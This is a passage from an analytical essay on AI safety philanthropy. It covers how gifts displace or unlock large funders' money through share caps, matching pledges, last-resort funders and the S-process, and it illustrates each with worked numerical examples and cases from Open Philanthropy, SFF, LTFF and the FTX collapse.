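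The rule also protects small funders. If a lab needs $10 million and the smaller of two equally keen funders can pay at most $4 million, the larger one first covers the $6 million that the smaller one can't. They split the remaining $4 million equally, so the larger funder pays $8 million and the smaller one $2 million. Using GiveWell's 2015 figures, and assuming individuals could give at most $15 million, Good Ventures would have paid about 92 percent of the $88.8 million under this rule, close to Hoffman's estimate. Cotton-Barratt and Leather's work is preliminary, done in about a week of an internship, and covers only two donors, while AI safety projects often have more.

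AI safety could soon have many donors who are harder to negotiate with. Smith asked Berger how large Coefficient might become after Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and Berger said there was basically no way to know, because Anthropic's donors are a bunch of individuals. If hundreds of employees start giving separately, Coefficient will face a problem like the one Good Ventures faced in 2015. If Coefficient filled every funding gap, the new donors would have little reason to support the same labs, but if it left half of each gap open and they were slow to give, a lab could lose a year of research.

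Displacement from carried-over gaps depends on what a lab needs. A plan to buy computing time may still be there next year, but a researcher who gets no offer may take a job at an AI company. If 90 percent of the unfilled need for computing survives each year and a large funder pays half, an outside gift for computing has a long-run f of 0.82. If only a quarter of the unfilled need for new hires survives, f for a gift toward hiring is 0.14. A donor who fears displacement by a funder with a fixed share would do better to pay for the researcher.

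## Caps on one funder's share of a grantee's budget

A share cap limits the fraction of a grantee's budget that may come from one funder, so the most that funder can give rises as the grantee raises money elsewhere. When the cap is keeping the funder from giving more, a gift from someone else leads it to increase its own grant. By contrast, a funder that splits a gap commits to its share regardless of what others give.

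### How much an outside dollar unlocks

If a funder gives F and everyone else gives X, a cap of c means that F can be at most c × (F + X). Solving for F gives:

F ≤ X × c / (1 − c)

If a funder caps its share of a grantee's budget at c, each dollar from other sources raises the most the funder can give by c / (1 − c) dollars. That is $1 with a cap of 50 percent, $1.50 with 60 percent and $4 with 80 percent.

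Suppose a large funder wants a group to have $4 million but caps its own share at 50 percent. Until other donors have given $2 million, the large funder can at most match what they give. After that, it gives a dollar less for each additional dollar they give, so the total stays at $4 million. The last column uses the displacement formula with g = 10 and n = 4.

| Others give | Large funder gives | Group's total | Value of the next outside dollar |
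|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | 16 |
| $1M | $1M | $2M | 16 |
| $2M | $2M | $4M | 4 |
| $3M | $1M | $4M | 4 |

An outside dollar is worth 2 × 10 − 4 = 16 in the first range, where f is −1, but only 4 in the second, where f is 1. A donor's dollar to the same group can therefore do four times as much good in one year as in the next, if other people's gifts push the group past $2 million in between.

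One gift can fall in both ranges. If the group has raised $1.5 million from others and a donor adds $1 million, the first half of the gift draws in $500,000 from the large funder and the second half displaces $500,000. The large funder gives $1.5 million with or without the gift, so it seems not to have reacted. The gift is worth 10 per dollar on average. A donor who thinks the two ranges are equally likely should expect the same value per dollar from a small gift.

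A higher cap makes the first range shorter but makes each outside dollar within it more valuable. At 80 percent, an outside dollar is worth 5 × 10 − 4 × 4 = 34, but only until others have given $800,000. A donor therefore needs to know the cap, how much the large funder wants the group to have, and how much others have already promised.

### How strictly funders apply caps

In 2017 Open Philanthropy wrote that it typically avoided providing more than half of an organization's funding, because depending too much on one funder would make the organization "fragile." It sometimes filled a group's funding gap only until its contribution matched that of all other donors combined, which is the first range in the table.

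The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received a grant on roughly these terms that year. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) describes a grant of $3.75 million over three years, intended to support about half of MIRI's annual budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the $1.25 million a year was half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to use. The increase also depended on MIRI's ability to raise the other half. Open Philanthropy was open to giving more if MIRI could use the money well and raised enough elsewhere to keep Open Philanthropy's share at half or less.

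This was a much weaker promise than a match. Open Philanthropy had already fixed its grant for three years, so an extra gift to MIRI in 2018 would not have automatically brought in more of its money. The gift could only have made room for a later increase, which Open Philanthropy, still skeptical of MIRI's research, also had to consider worthwhile. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy (2019) added $2.65 million over two years. If MIRI spent both grants evenly, they provided nearly $2.6 million a year, slightly more than the whole annual budget MIRI had projected in 2017. MIRI's budget would have had to double from that projection to keep Open Philanthropy's share at half. The next grant, in 2020, was for $7.7 million, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020).

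Karnofsky later said in an interview that people had exaggerated the policy. He said Open Philanthropy was only nervous about providing more than half of a grantee's budget, and that it did so for many organizations, sometimes providing 95 percent. He thought outside gifts did draw in some Open Philanthropy money, but less than a dollar for each dollar given. If an outside dollar brings in 25 cents, f is −0.25 and the dollar is worth 11.5, which is more than 10 but far less than 16.

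Coefficient Giving could not have spent its recent AI safety budgets under a strict 50 percent cap. If it had provided no more than half of any grantee's budget in 2025, it could have given no more to AI safety than all other funders combined. By Manifund's estimates, about $250 million would then have stayed unspent or gone to other causes. Those estimates leave out government and company money, which would have raised the limit somewhat. In 2026 the amount above the limit is smaller, at about $150 million.

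Caps can still apply to particular groups, and the grantee may set them itself. Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees do, which creates what Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match with Good Ventures. In the example above, the match lasts only until the others have given $2 million, after which ordinary funging resumes between the same two funders.

A donor who hears of such a match should also ask whose money counts as a separate source. Moskovitz now gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) as well as Good Ventures. If a group treats an SFF grant as independent of Good Ventures, his money in that grant could unlock more of his money from Good Ventures. If the group instead traces each dollar back to its donor, part of the SFF grant counts toward the cap.

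### The US public support test

American tax law gives charities another reason to limit their dependence on one donor. A charity that draws too little of its money from the public can lose its status as a public charity and become a private foundation, which faces stricter rules. The main test requires at least one-third of a charity's support over five years to come from the general public or government grants, according to the IRS's *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. The IRS says a charity with between 10 percent and one-third can still qualify if all the facts and circumstances show that it is in the nature of a publicly supported organization. An alternative test exists for charities that earn much of their income from activities such as selling services.

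A large gift counts as public support only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Public Counsel's *Public Support Test 2020* (2025) gives the example of a charity with $100,000 of support, which can count only the first $2,000 of any one donor's gift. The limit generally doesn't apply to grants from governments or publicly supported charities.

Suppose an AI safety lab receives $10 million over five years, so it can count at most $200,000 from each donor. A private foundation gives $6.8 million, and hundreds of people give the other $3.2 million in small amounts. The lab counts $3.4 million, or 34 percent, and passes the one-third test. If the foundation had given $7 million of the $10 million, the lab would have counted only 32 percent and needed the facts-and-circumstances route. For a lab whose other donors are all small, the test therefore works like a cap of nearly 69 percent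 on the foundation's share, and each additional dollar from small donors lets the foundation give about $2.19 more.

If two wealthy people give the $3.2 million instead, $1.6 million each, the lab can count only $200,000 from each of them and from the foundation. That totals 6 percent, so the lab fails both versions of the test. A second large donor can bring the lab under a funder's 50 percent cap while doing almost nothing for its tax status. In a field where a few rich people supply most of the money, the tax test could be harder to meet than the funder's cap.

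Under the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011), a charity that passes the public support test one year is also covered for the next, so it is at risk of becoming a private foundation only if it fails two years in a row. The test applies to the legal charity, not to each project inside it. Several of SFF's grantees, such as AI Safety Camp, receive their money through a sponsoring charity, so the result depends on the sponsor's mix of donors.

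From mid-2015, most of Open Philanthropy's grants came from a donor-advised fund, an account at another organization that formally makes the grant (Toner, *Our Grantmaking So Far*). If that organization is a publicly supported charity, the 2 percent limit may not apply. Even so, Lewis Bollard, who ran Open Philanthropy's farm animal program, wrote in December 2016 that the test was one reason Open Philanthropy couldn't meet all the remaining needs of the charity Compassion in World Farming.

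### What a cap protects and what it costs

Karnofsky's main concern was the relationship between funder and grantee. A group that gets nearly all its money from one foundation may be afraid to criticize it, has little reason to listen to anyone else, and has no other supporters to turn to if the two fall out. In AI safety, this could distort research as well as management, because a lab might avoid publishing results that undercut its funder's favorite approach. A 50 percent cap reduces that pressure but doesn't remove it, since few labs could lose half their budget and carry on as before.

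Political groups have a more specific reason for a cap, since their influence depends partly on who funds them. For such a group, the last dollar from a distant foundation may do less good than the first, even if the group has plenty of useful work to spend it on. In the formula, g falls as the large funder's share rises.

Partial funding can also help the funder. Toner writes that Open Philanthropy sometimes paid for only part of a request in the hope that others would join. This also tested whether the project needed Open Philanthropy's money, since other funders who quickly supplied the rest might have paid for the whole project. Like Ali, Coefficient Giving worried in *Good Ventures and giving now vs later 2016 update* (2016) that closing every good funding gap would drive other donors away.

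But a cap can also leave valuable work unfunded. Suppose the large funder in the first example still wants the group to have $4 million, but other donors will give only $500,000. Without a cap, the large funder would pay $3.5 million. With a 50 percent cap, it pays $500,000, the group has $1 million, and the remaining $3 million goes to the funder's next use. If each dollar produces 10 units at the group and 4 in the next use, the cap loses 18 million units. The group's independence would have to be worth at least that much to justify the cap.

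The smaller group may not be any safer. If the large funder leaves, the group has $500,000 left with or without the cap. With the cap, it loses half of its budget instead of seven-eighths and has fewer people to lay off, but only because it hired fewer. A cap makes a group more likely to survive losing its main funder if it leads the group to find new donors, or if it prevents commitments, such as a long lease, that the group couldn't meet without that funder.

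A cap may lead grantees to raise more money elsewhere. Andreoni and Payne found that American charities raised less money after receiving government grants, and a cap creates the opposite incentive, because each dollar the group raises brings a second one from the large funder. But a small lab's director may be the only person who can persuade donors, and fundraising takes time from research. A new group with no other supporters is worst off, since a strict cap prevents the large funder from giving it anything.

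Caps can also conflict with one another. A group that requires every funder to stay below half of its budget needs at least three funders. If only two funders are interested and each refuses to give more than 40 percent, no budget satisfies both caps. If both caps are exactly 50 percent, the two must give equal amounts, whether that is nothing or $2 million each, so they need to agree on a figure and commit to it together.

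A funder can avoid much of the downside of a cap by treating it as a goal for later years. It might pay 90 percent of a new lab's budget in the first year and 70 percent in the second, and tell the lab from the start what share it expects to pay by the third. Outside donors no longer get an immediate match, but a promising lab doesn't have to wait for them.

### Matching offers from Open Philanthropy

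A match states the rate at which a funder will respond to other donors' gifts, which a cap only implies, but the stated rate can be misleading. *The counterfactual validity of donation matching* gives the example of a foundation that matches small donors one to one and then makes up any shortfall from $5 million. If small donors give less than $2.5 million, each dollar they give saves the foundation a dollar and the charity still ends up with $5 million, so f is 1 although the advertised match suggests −1. By contrast, one contributor to a 2014 matching fund for the nonprofit CFAR promised to pay only the percentage of the pledge that the fundraiser earned and expected to save the rest, so donations to that fundraiser did increase how much the contributor gave.

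In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered the Long-Term Future Fund, which made many small AI safety grants, $2 for each $1 that other people gave, up to $3.5 million over six months. It made the same offer to the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism projects. The match replaced fixed grants. Linch (2023), one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, acknowledged that under the old arrangement an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give a dollar less.

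The match was meant to make the two funds more independent. A two-to-one match lets the large funder supply two-thirds of the matched total, the same share a 67 percent cap would allow. That was less than the 84 percent of its 2022 funding that the EA Infrastructure Fund had received from Open Philanthropy, but the Long-Term Future Fund had received only 40 percent, so its dependence could have risen during the match. The size of Open Philanthropy's contribution now depended on other donors' opinion of each fund. To avoid replacing one dominant funder with another, Open Philanthropy excluded very large donors, such as those who gave more than $5 million a year across the two funds.

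Claire Zabel, a senior program officer at Open Philanthropy, wrote that the foundation would otherwise probably have spent the matching money on other grants in its longtermist program, which aims to protect humanity's long-term future. The match added two dollars to every dollar donated to the Long-Term Future Fund. If a donor valued a dollar at the fund at 10 and a dollar of those other grants at 4, a matched dollar was worth 3 × 10 − 2 × 4 = 22. If the donor shared most of Open Philanthropy's priorities and valued the other grants at 9, a matched dollar was worth 12, or 20 percent more than an unmatched one.

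Even that gain required the donor's gift to change how much Open Philanthropy paid. By mid-September 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund had raised about $1.1 million, counting reliable promises, and by December 21 donors had claimed the full $3.5 million match. Someone who gave in October probably brought the matching money forward by a few weeks without increasing it, since later donors would have claimed the rest. For that person f was close to 0. The EA Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million by December and expected to miss its end-of-January deadline, so a gift there was much more likely to draw in an extra $2.

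Coefficient Giving has also occasionally offered grantees formal one-to-one matches to help them diversify their funding, and it invites people who give more than $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about these matches. A donor who asks could also find out how likely the grantee is to use up the match without the donor's gift.

### SFF's matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) began offering matching grants in 2025 and continued in 2026, according to the grants directory Granted AI. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains that applicants choose how much SFF's donors will pay for each outside dollar, from 25 cents to $4. Applicants can also ask for part of the money as an ordinary grant. In 2025, SFF listed $8.83 million in matching pledges from Jaan Tallinn to 29 groups, about a quarter of all the money it recommended that year. The groups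 would have had to raise about $15.4 million from others to claim the full amount.

The table shows four of those pledges. The last column again uses g = 10 and n = 4, and rests on the assumption that the outside dollar causes the matching payment.

| Group | Pledge | Paid per outside dollar | Outside money needed | Value of an outside dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing Future Foundation | $270,000 | $3.00 | $90,000 | 28 |
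| MIRI | $1,392,000 | $1.00 | $1,392,000 | 16 |
| Timaeus | $206,000 | $0.75 | $275,000 | 14.5 |
| FAR AI | $719,000 | $0.25 | $2,876,000 | 11.5 |

That assumption often won't hold. SFF counts donations from people who have never heard of the pledge, and donations planned or promised before it, provided the money arrives afterward. It excludes money that comes directly or indirectly from the round's own donors, and an applicant can exclude other sources, such as a foundation that supports it every year. Unless FAR AI excluded its much larger support from Open Philanthropy, a single installment of that support could have used up the entire pledge, leaving none for a small donor's gift to unlock.

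Small gifts can also fail to unlock matching money because too few others give. SFF pays out only if a group has earned at least $10,000 in matching money in a quarter, so at 25 cents per dollar, the group must raise $40,000 that quarter before it gets any. Tallinn keeps any pledged money that a group doesn't claim and could spend it in a later round, so n is the value of whatever those later grants achieve.

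The pledges also affect which groups SFF supports. Its software gives extra weight to applicants who ask for a match, because it credits the pledge with the outside money needed to claim it. A lower matching rate adds more weight, since each dollar from Tallinn then requires more from others. The calculation allows for the chance that a group won't claim its full pledge, but SFF's outline includes no deduction for donations that would have come anyway or for what the donors would otherwise have done with their money.

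Suppose a group claims a $100,000 pledge by raising $100,000, half of which it would have raised without the match. If the group's work is worth 10 per dollar throughout, the software calculates the pledge's value as twice that of an ordinary grant. But the pledge attracted only $50,000, so it is worth 1.5 times an ordinary grant. If the donors would otherwise have spent that $50,000 on something worth 4 per dollar, the figure falls to 1.3. The software can therefore favor a group with many loyal donors over one that has to find new donors, although diversifying the field's funding is one of the program's goals.

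## Funders of last resort

A funder of last resort lets other funders decide first, then pays for whichever remaining projects clear its funding bar. It waits to learn which projects the others won't fund, whereas a funder with a share cap waits because it wants other donors to pay part of the bill. Nobody else was going to pay for the projects it funds, so its displacement rate, f, is close to 0, but f rises once other funders start to count on the last-resort funder.

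### When other funders expect a rescue

Suppose three safety projects each cost $1 million, and two funders agree that project A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and C is worth 6. The main funder has $2 million and pays for A and B. The last-resort funder, whose bar is 5, then pays for C. Without its grant, C would get nothing, so f is 0.

Now suppose the main funder realizes that the last-resort funder would also pay for B. The main funder could instead fund another project, D, which it values at 5 and the last-resort funder values at 0. If it drops B and pays for D, the last-resort funder pays for both B and C. The three safety projects still go ahead, but the last-resort funder has spent an extra $1 million and has in effect paid for D. A grant from the main funder to B would only save the last-resort funder money, so its f is 1.

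The main funder gets 10 + 8 + 6 = 24 if it pays for A and B. The table shows what it gets if it pays for A and D, assuming it places no value on money the last-resort funder saves.

| Last-resort funder's policy | Last-resort funder pays for | Main funder gets |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for everything above its bar | B and C | 29 |
| Spend a fixed $1 million on the best project left | B | 23 |
| Refuse B, which the main funder could have paid for | C | 21 |

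Dropping B benefits the main funder only under the first policy. With a fixed budget, a grant to B still has an f of 1, but the money it frees now goes to C. The main funder values C at 6, more than D, so it keeps paying for B. This protection is partial, because if D were worth 7, the main funder would drop B and let C fail. If the last-resort funder refused B, the main funder would drop B only if D were worth more than 8.

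But the main funder may not believe that the last-resort funder will refuse B. By the time the last-resort funder considers B, the main funder has already spent its money on D, and B is the best project left. A budget set in advance, or a public rule about which projects are eligible, is easier to believe than a promise to let a good project fail.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as one of four funds through which the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, let specialists allocate other people's donations. Its first manager, Nick Beckstead, also made grants at Open Philanthropy. He was supposed to use the fund for grants he wanted to make but couldn't through his employer.

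Beckstead found fewer of these than he expected, partly because Open Philanthropy's own funding grew so quickly. He had mainly wanted to make his Open Philanthropy grants larger, which largely explained his choices for the fund. Extra money for groups that Open Philanthropy already supported was more exposed to funging than money for groups it had refused. He made his last grants in July 2018. He thought the fund needed managers who had more time for it and couldn't make most of their grants by other means.

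His successors made many small grants. Between January 2022 and April 2023 the fund accepted 37.4 percent of applications and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, averaging about $37,000 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants were usually at least ten times that size. By late 2024 the fund was arguing for more donations by pointing to gaps like this one. It took applications all year, backed unproven researchers and considered projects that other funders found too strange or too risky for their reputations. It also offered to support areas that larger funders had left for reasons other than impact.

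Other funders sometimes counted on the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy set an early deadline for one of its programs for graduate students, partly to give its staff time to process applications. Bastian Stern, who worked there, suggested that students who discovered too late that they needed money could try the fund. Without the fund, the early deadline would have hurt those students more, and Open Philanthropy might have had a stronger reason to hire staff and move the deadline later.

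The fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, one of its managers recalled that few others had made AI safety grants in 2017. Other funders had since set up large programs for technical research, career changes, policy and training. As these programs grew, more of the fund's applicants could have found money elsewhere, so its f had probably risen.

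The manager's other reasons were that the fund's managers had work they considered more valuable, and that some of the most exciting grants were the hardest to make from inside CEA. Grants to individuals, to for-profit companies or for work close to policy could create legal or reputational risks, and the manager had increasingly avoided proposals that would be difficult for CEA. This is a serious problem for a funder of last resort, because difficult grants are the ones other funders are most likely to refuse.

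The fund had about $3.7 million left. Its managers kept control of about $2.8 million, which they planned to spend mostly through Lightcone Commons on existing applicants and similar projects. The other $0.9 million went to start the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, which also makes small grants and accepts applications at any time. The managers chose a new name so that donors would judge the new team on its own record.

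### Who stepped in after FTX collapsed

When a funder withdraws, how other funders respond gives some evidence of what its grants had been displacing. If a lab loses a $1 million grant and other funders replace $600,000, the lost grant's f was probably about 0.6. After a very large withdrawal, though, the remaining funders may not be able to replace much, even if they would easily have covered any one of the lost grants.

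The field's largest withdrawal came in 2022. The FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, launched that February with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. Fortune (2022) reported that it had awarded $160 million by September. On November 11, Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, filed for bankruptcy and the fund's staff announced their resignation. According to a Reuters report summarized by the American Bankruptcy Institute, some university researchers never received their promised grants, while others tried to repay theirs before anyone ordered them to.

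In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, Open Philanthropy invited applications from affected grantees in AI safety, biosecurity and community building, but didn't promise to replace their grants. It said it would use its normal standard, with some allowance for the benefits of stability, and warned that it might turn down a sizable fraction of applicants. It had also just paused most of its other new grants in these areas.

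One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy guarantee to cover any money that the bankruptcy court later took back from grantees. An Open Philanthropy employee replied that the organization didn't expect to offer this. Another reader pointed out that insurance can make a lawsuit more likely, because people are keener to sue someone who can pay. This is the three-project problem again, with creditors in place of the main funder.

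Stern told other large donors that they could contribute to the rescue, "effectively funging us," or ask Open Philanthropy to forward applications to them. A contribution to the rescue probably had an f close to 1, since it paid for grants that Open Philanthropy was prepared to make. A donor who asked for the applications could look for good projects that Open Philanthropy had refused, for which f would be close to 0.

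The rescued grantees included Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, who received $350,000 over three years to study how neural networks generalize, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy separately recorded a total of $753,162 to a group of individuals for career changes. The full size of the rescue is harder to establish, and someone who asked about it on the original announcement five months later got no reply there.

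Some grantees covered the loss themselves. The news organization ProPublica learned that the remaining payments from Bankman-Fried's family foundation were on hold, and its leaders told employees they would use other resources to continue the work. If those resources came from ProPublica's other projects, the withdrawal hurt those projects instead.

The rescue took a lot of staff time. Ajeya Cotra began making grants at Open Philanthropy in the fall of 2022 and was soon working full time on former FTX grantees, most of them academics, until about late January 2023. In *New roles on my team* (2023), she wrote that until October 2023 she had been the only person there who focused mainly on technical AI safety, and that she hadn't had time to open a general call for applications. She thought that with more staff the program could readily double its spending of roughly $25 million a year, so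 the staff time spent on the rescue may have been scarcer than the money.

Open Philanthropy also raised its funding bar, partly because of the rescue. In addition, less money was available from other funders, the fall in Meta's share price had reduced Moskovitz's wealth, and the number of good applicants was growing. Karnofsky reported in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023) that, of the money Open Philanthropy had granted over the previous 18 months for AI safety, biosecurity and related work, about 40 percent would have clearly met the new bar and another 30 percent would have met it under certain conditions.

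A higher funding bar also means that each rescue displaces a more valuable project. If Open Philanthropy saved a project worth 10 and therefore had to refuse another worth 7, the rescue added only 3, even if nobody else would have saved the first project.

### Good Ventures leaves some areas

In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a few areas that made up less than 5 percent of its annual giving. They included the welfare of wild animals and farmed invertebrates, and research on whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Moskovitz said that the grants used up attention and energy as well as money, and that he hoped other donors would take over.

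Other funders replaced this money unevenly. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that had relied on it, found another foundation to support its work on insects through 2026. Its other work on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding several months later. It raised some money for research on AI sentience but secured no long-term commitments. The new foundation's response suggests that f might have been high for Good Ventures' earlier grants for insect work, but it was probably lower for the rest.

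Good Ventures reversed some of this in October 2025, when it became willing to fund research on AI sentience again and to consider a wider range of conservative AI policy groups case by case. A donor who stepped in during 2024 might have displaced nothing that year, but their next gift could displace Good Ventures' money. Donors can therefore no longer assume that a gift to a conservative AI policy group has an f of 0 without checking whether Good Ventures would consider that group.

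### Can outside donors do 2 to 5 times as much good?

In 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that it could typically direct outside donors to grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It didn't publish a calculation, but it gave four reasons. First, Good Ventures passes over some excellent projects. Second, many groups, especially in policy, need a wider range of donors. Third, other funders can correct Coefficient Giving's mistakes. It admitted that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been supporting such work in the meantime. Fourth, the whole field is short of money. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change.

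The general shortage is a good reason to give to AI safety, but it doesn't support the ratio. The shortage also makes Good Ventures' marginal grants more valuable, so it gives an outside donor no advantage over Good Ventures.

The need for a wider range of donors can support the ratio, but how much depends on how Coefficient counted matching money. If a dollar in Good Ventures' marginal grant is worth 1, an outside dollar that goes to a group whose work is worth 1.5 per dollar and draws in a dollar from Good Ventures produces 2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2. The 1 subtracted is what Good Ventures' dollar would have produced elsewhere. If Coefficient forgot to subtract it, an outside dollar to a group no better than the marginal grant would also appear to be worth 2. With the subtraction, the group's work would have to be worth 3 per dollar for the outside dollar to produce 5.

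The case is most convincing for projects that Good Ventures passes over. But the estimate describes opportunities for donors who ask for advice, so someone who gives to a well-known lab without asking has no reason to expect the same advantage.

Large gifts from AI company staff would probably reduce the ratio. Suppose there is room for $50 million in grants that do 5 times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, another $100 million in grants that do 3 times as much, and another $150 million in grants that do twice as much. If new donors fill all of these gaps, their $300 million does 2.8 times as much good on average as the same amount in marginal grants, and the next donor's money does only as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant.

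New money could also make the ratio misleading by lowering the value of Good Ventures' marginal grant. If other donors took over some of its grants and the value of its marginal dollar fell from 1 to 0.5, an outside grant worth 1 would again look twice as good. But the outside donor's dollar would do less good than the grants worth 2 to 5 that were available before.

Some gaps would remain because AI company staff can't fill them. For example, a group that evaluates AI companies may not want money from those companies' employees. Other gaps might remain because nobody has noticed them. The manager who announced the Long-Term Future Fund's closure doubted that the time needed to evaluate applications was the main obstacle to spending billions well, and was more concerned about spotting important ideas that others underrate. If the new donors all rely on the same few advisers, they may fill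 only the familiar gaps. A grant from a donor with independent knowledge could then still do several times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant.

### Projects that others turned down

A project may have reached the last-resort funder because everyone else had a good reason to refuse it. *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) gives anonymized examples, mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund. One academic described a research idea as new, but a scientist in a neighboring field said it was a common line of inquiry. Another applicant had reported no results from an earlier grant. In some cases, fund managers found credible evidence of misconduct, such as plagiarism or faked data. Other funders later paid for many of the rejected projects.

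Some donors told one of the fund's managers that they had supported projects because they were confident the fund would have done so, only more slowly. If they were right, f was 1, and their donations let the projects start sooner and freed the fund's money for its next grants. In fact, the fund had already rejected several of these projects. For those, f may have been 0, but the donors had paid for work that the fund considered too weak.

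A last-resort funder can have a much worse record than the main funder even if it judges projects equally well. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are good, and the main funder accepts 80 percent of the good ones and 10 percent of the bad ones. It funds 32 good projects and 6 bad ones, so 84 percent of its grants go to good projects. Of the 62 projects left, only 8 are good. If the last-resort funder accepts good and bad projects at the same rates, and its mistakes are independent of the main funder's, it funds about 6 good projects and 5 bad ones, so about 54 percent of its grants go to good projects. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the main funder, it rejects all 62.

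These figures assume that the main funder judged every project on its merits. If it refused a group of projects because of their politics, or never saw them, the share of good ones among them could still be 40 percent. A last-resort funder could then do as well as the main funder. Good Ventures' withdrawal made this situation more common. A commenter replying to Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog on the forum) noted that Good Ventures had once accepted almost everything Open Philanthropy recommended. Outsiders could therefore take a missing grant as a sign that Open Philanthropy's staff didn't rate the project highly. Once the two organizations began to disagree, outsiders could no longer draw that conclusion.

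Funders also make mistakes. Linch described an applicant whose history had raised some concerns. Another funder paid for the project without investigating the concerns, and as far as Linch could later tell, none of them came true.

Austin Chen, the head of Manifund, replied to Linch that a few great successes could justify many failures. Two funders turned down Chen's company, the prediction market Manifold, before a third supported it. In one of Chen's examples, a funder backs 100 projects, of which one produces 1,000 units of value, four do 100 units of harm each and the rest achieve nothing. The total is 600, and careful screening could lose more value than it saves if it rejects the one success. But if two projects produce 1,000 units each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, the total is −1,000 and screening matters a great deal.

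Jeff Kaufman, another reader, noted that a startup investor can lose only the money invested, while a bad safety grant can damage the field. For example, a careless researcher might publish dangerous information. Chen still thought that the best projects would do much more good than the worst ones would do harm. That may be true of small research grants, where failure usually means a weak paper, but it is a riskier assumption for public advocacy or work with dangerous information.

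A last-resort funder can reduce the problem by asking the other funders why they refused. By August 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one Open Philanthropy team had been exchanging information fairly regularly for about a year, but privacy rules made this difficult for most applications. Manifund had checked with other funders on only about 2 of its roughly 20 grants, because Chen didn't want to bother them or slow down small grants.

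Funders can also share too much information. If the last-resort funder adopts the main funder's verdict, it repeats the main funder's mistakes and has nothing left to fund. Linch favored sharing evidence about an applicant's character, or an expert's view that the other funder couldn't easily get. He wouldn't share that a proposal had missed his own fund's bar, so the next funder would still have to judge the idea for itself.

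## Splitting the bill through a shared process

Two funders who both want to support a lab can agree to split the cost, but they have to negotiate again for every grantee they share. The S-process divides the costs of all their shared grantees at once. Evaluators and funders state the order in which they would spend money, and software calculates who pays for what. Jaan Tallinn has long used it to give through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). Oliver Habryka's nonprofit, Lightcone Infrastructure, helped develop the software, and in July 2026 it launched a version called Lightcone Commons for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

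### How rankings become grants

Each evaluator starts by estimating how much good an extra dollar would do at each project. Suppose an evaluator thinks a lab's first $200,000 is worth 10 units per dollar and its next $200,000 is worth 6, while a training program's first $300,000 is worth 8. With $200,000 to direct, this evaluator would give it all to the lab. With $500,000, the evaluator would give the other $300,000 to the training program, and would fund the lab's second $200,000 only with money beyond that.

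Funders then rank the evaluators in the same way. A funder might trust Alice's judgment most and give her the first $1 million, then divide the next million between Alice and Bob because Alice's remaining picks look no better than Bob's best. Funders on Lightcone Commons can also rank projects themselves. The software goes through the evaluators in turn, spending each one's money on whatever that evaluator values most given what each project has already received. The "S" stands for "simulation", because the software can rerun the round with different budgets or rankings.

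Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund vote on which projects to discuss, argue about them in meetings and can update their numbers until the last meeting ends. An evaluator also needs to list more projects than the expected budget would cover, because when other evaluators share the cost of the top projects, the money reaches projects further down the list.

The process favors projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that everyone mildly likes. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) reports that twelve evaluators in three groups recommended $19.01 million of Tallinn's money. One group recommended the entire $639,000 for the training program MATS. To give broadly liked projects a better chance, SFF added a simulated evaluator that averaged everyone's estimates. This evaluator directed $1.69 million,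 including $97,000 for the Future Society, a nonprofit that none of the three groups had funded.

Tallinn was the only funder in that round, so the software divided one person's money between evaluators. With several funders, the same arithmetic determines how much each pays.

### When two funders want the same project

Funders who want to support the same project split its cost in proportion to the money they are giving away in the round. Suppose funder A has $10 million and wants a project to receive $100,000, while funder B has $5 million and wants it to receive $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and B pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

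| Part of the project's budget | Funder A pays | Funder B pays |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | $66,667 | $33,333 |
| Next $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 |

Without B, A would have paid the full $100,000. B's $83,333 therefore adds $50,000 to the project and frees $33,333 for the next project on A's list, so the displacement rate, f, is 0.4. If B assigns a value of 10 to each dollar spent on the project and 4 to each dollar spent on A's next choice, B's money is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 per dollar.

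Without A, B would have paid the full $150,000. A's $66,667 therefore adds nothing to the project and frees the same amount for B's next choice, so f is 1 for A. In general, each dollar from the funder who wants less for a shared project displaces a dollar from the other funder.

A may put some of the $33,333 it saves back into the same project if the next item on its list is another $20,000 for that project and B hasn't already paid for it. The calculation above assumes that A would rather fund something else.

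In the S-process, the project gets $150,000, the larger of the two amounts, so A can't reduce the total by thinking it should be smaller. Under Habryka's halfway rule, A would have paid half of $100,000 and B half of $150,000, and A's lower figure would have reduced the total to $125,000.

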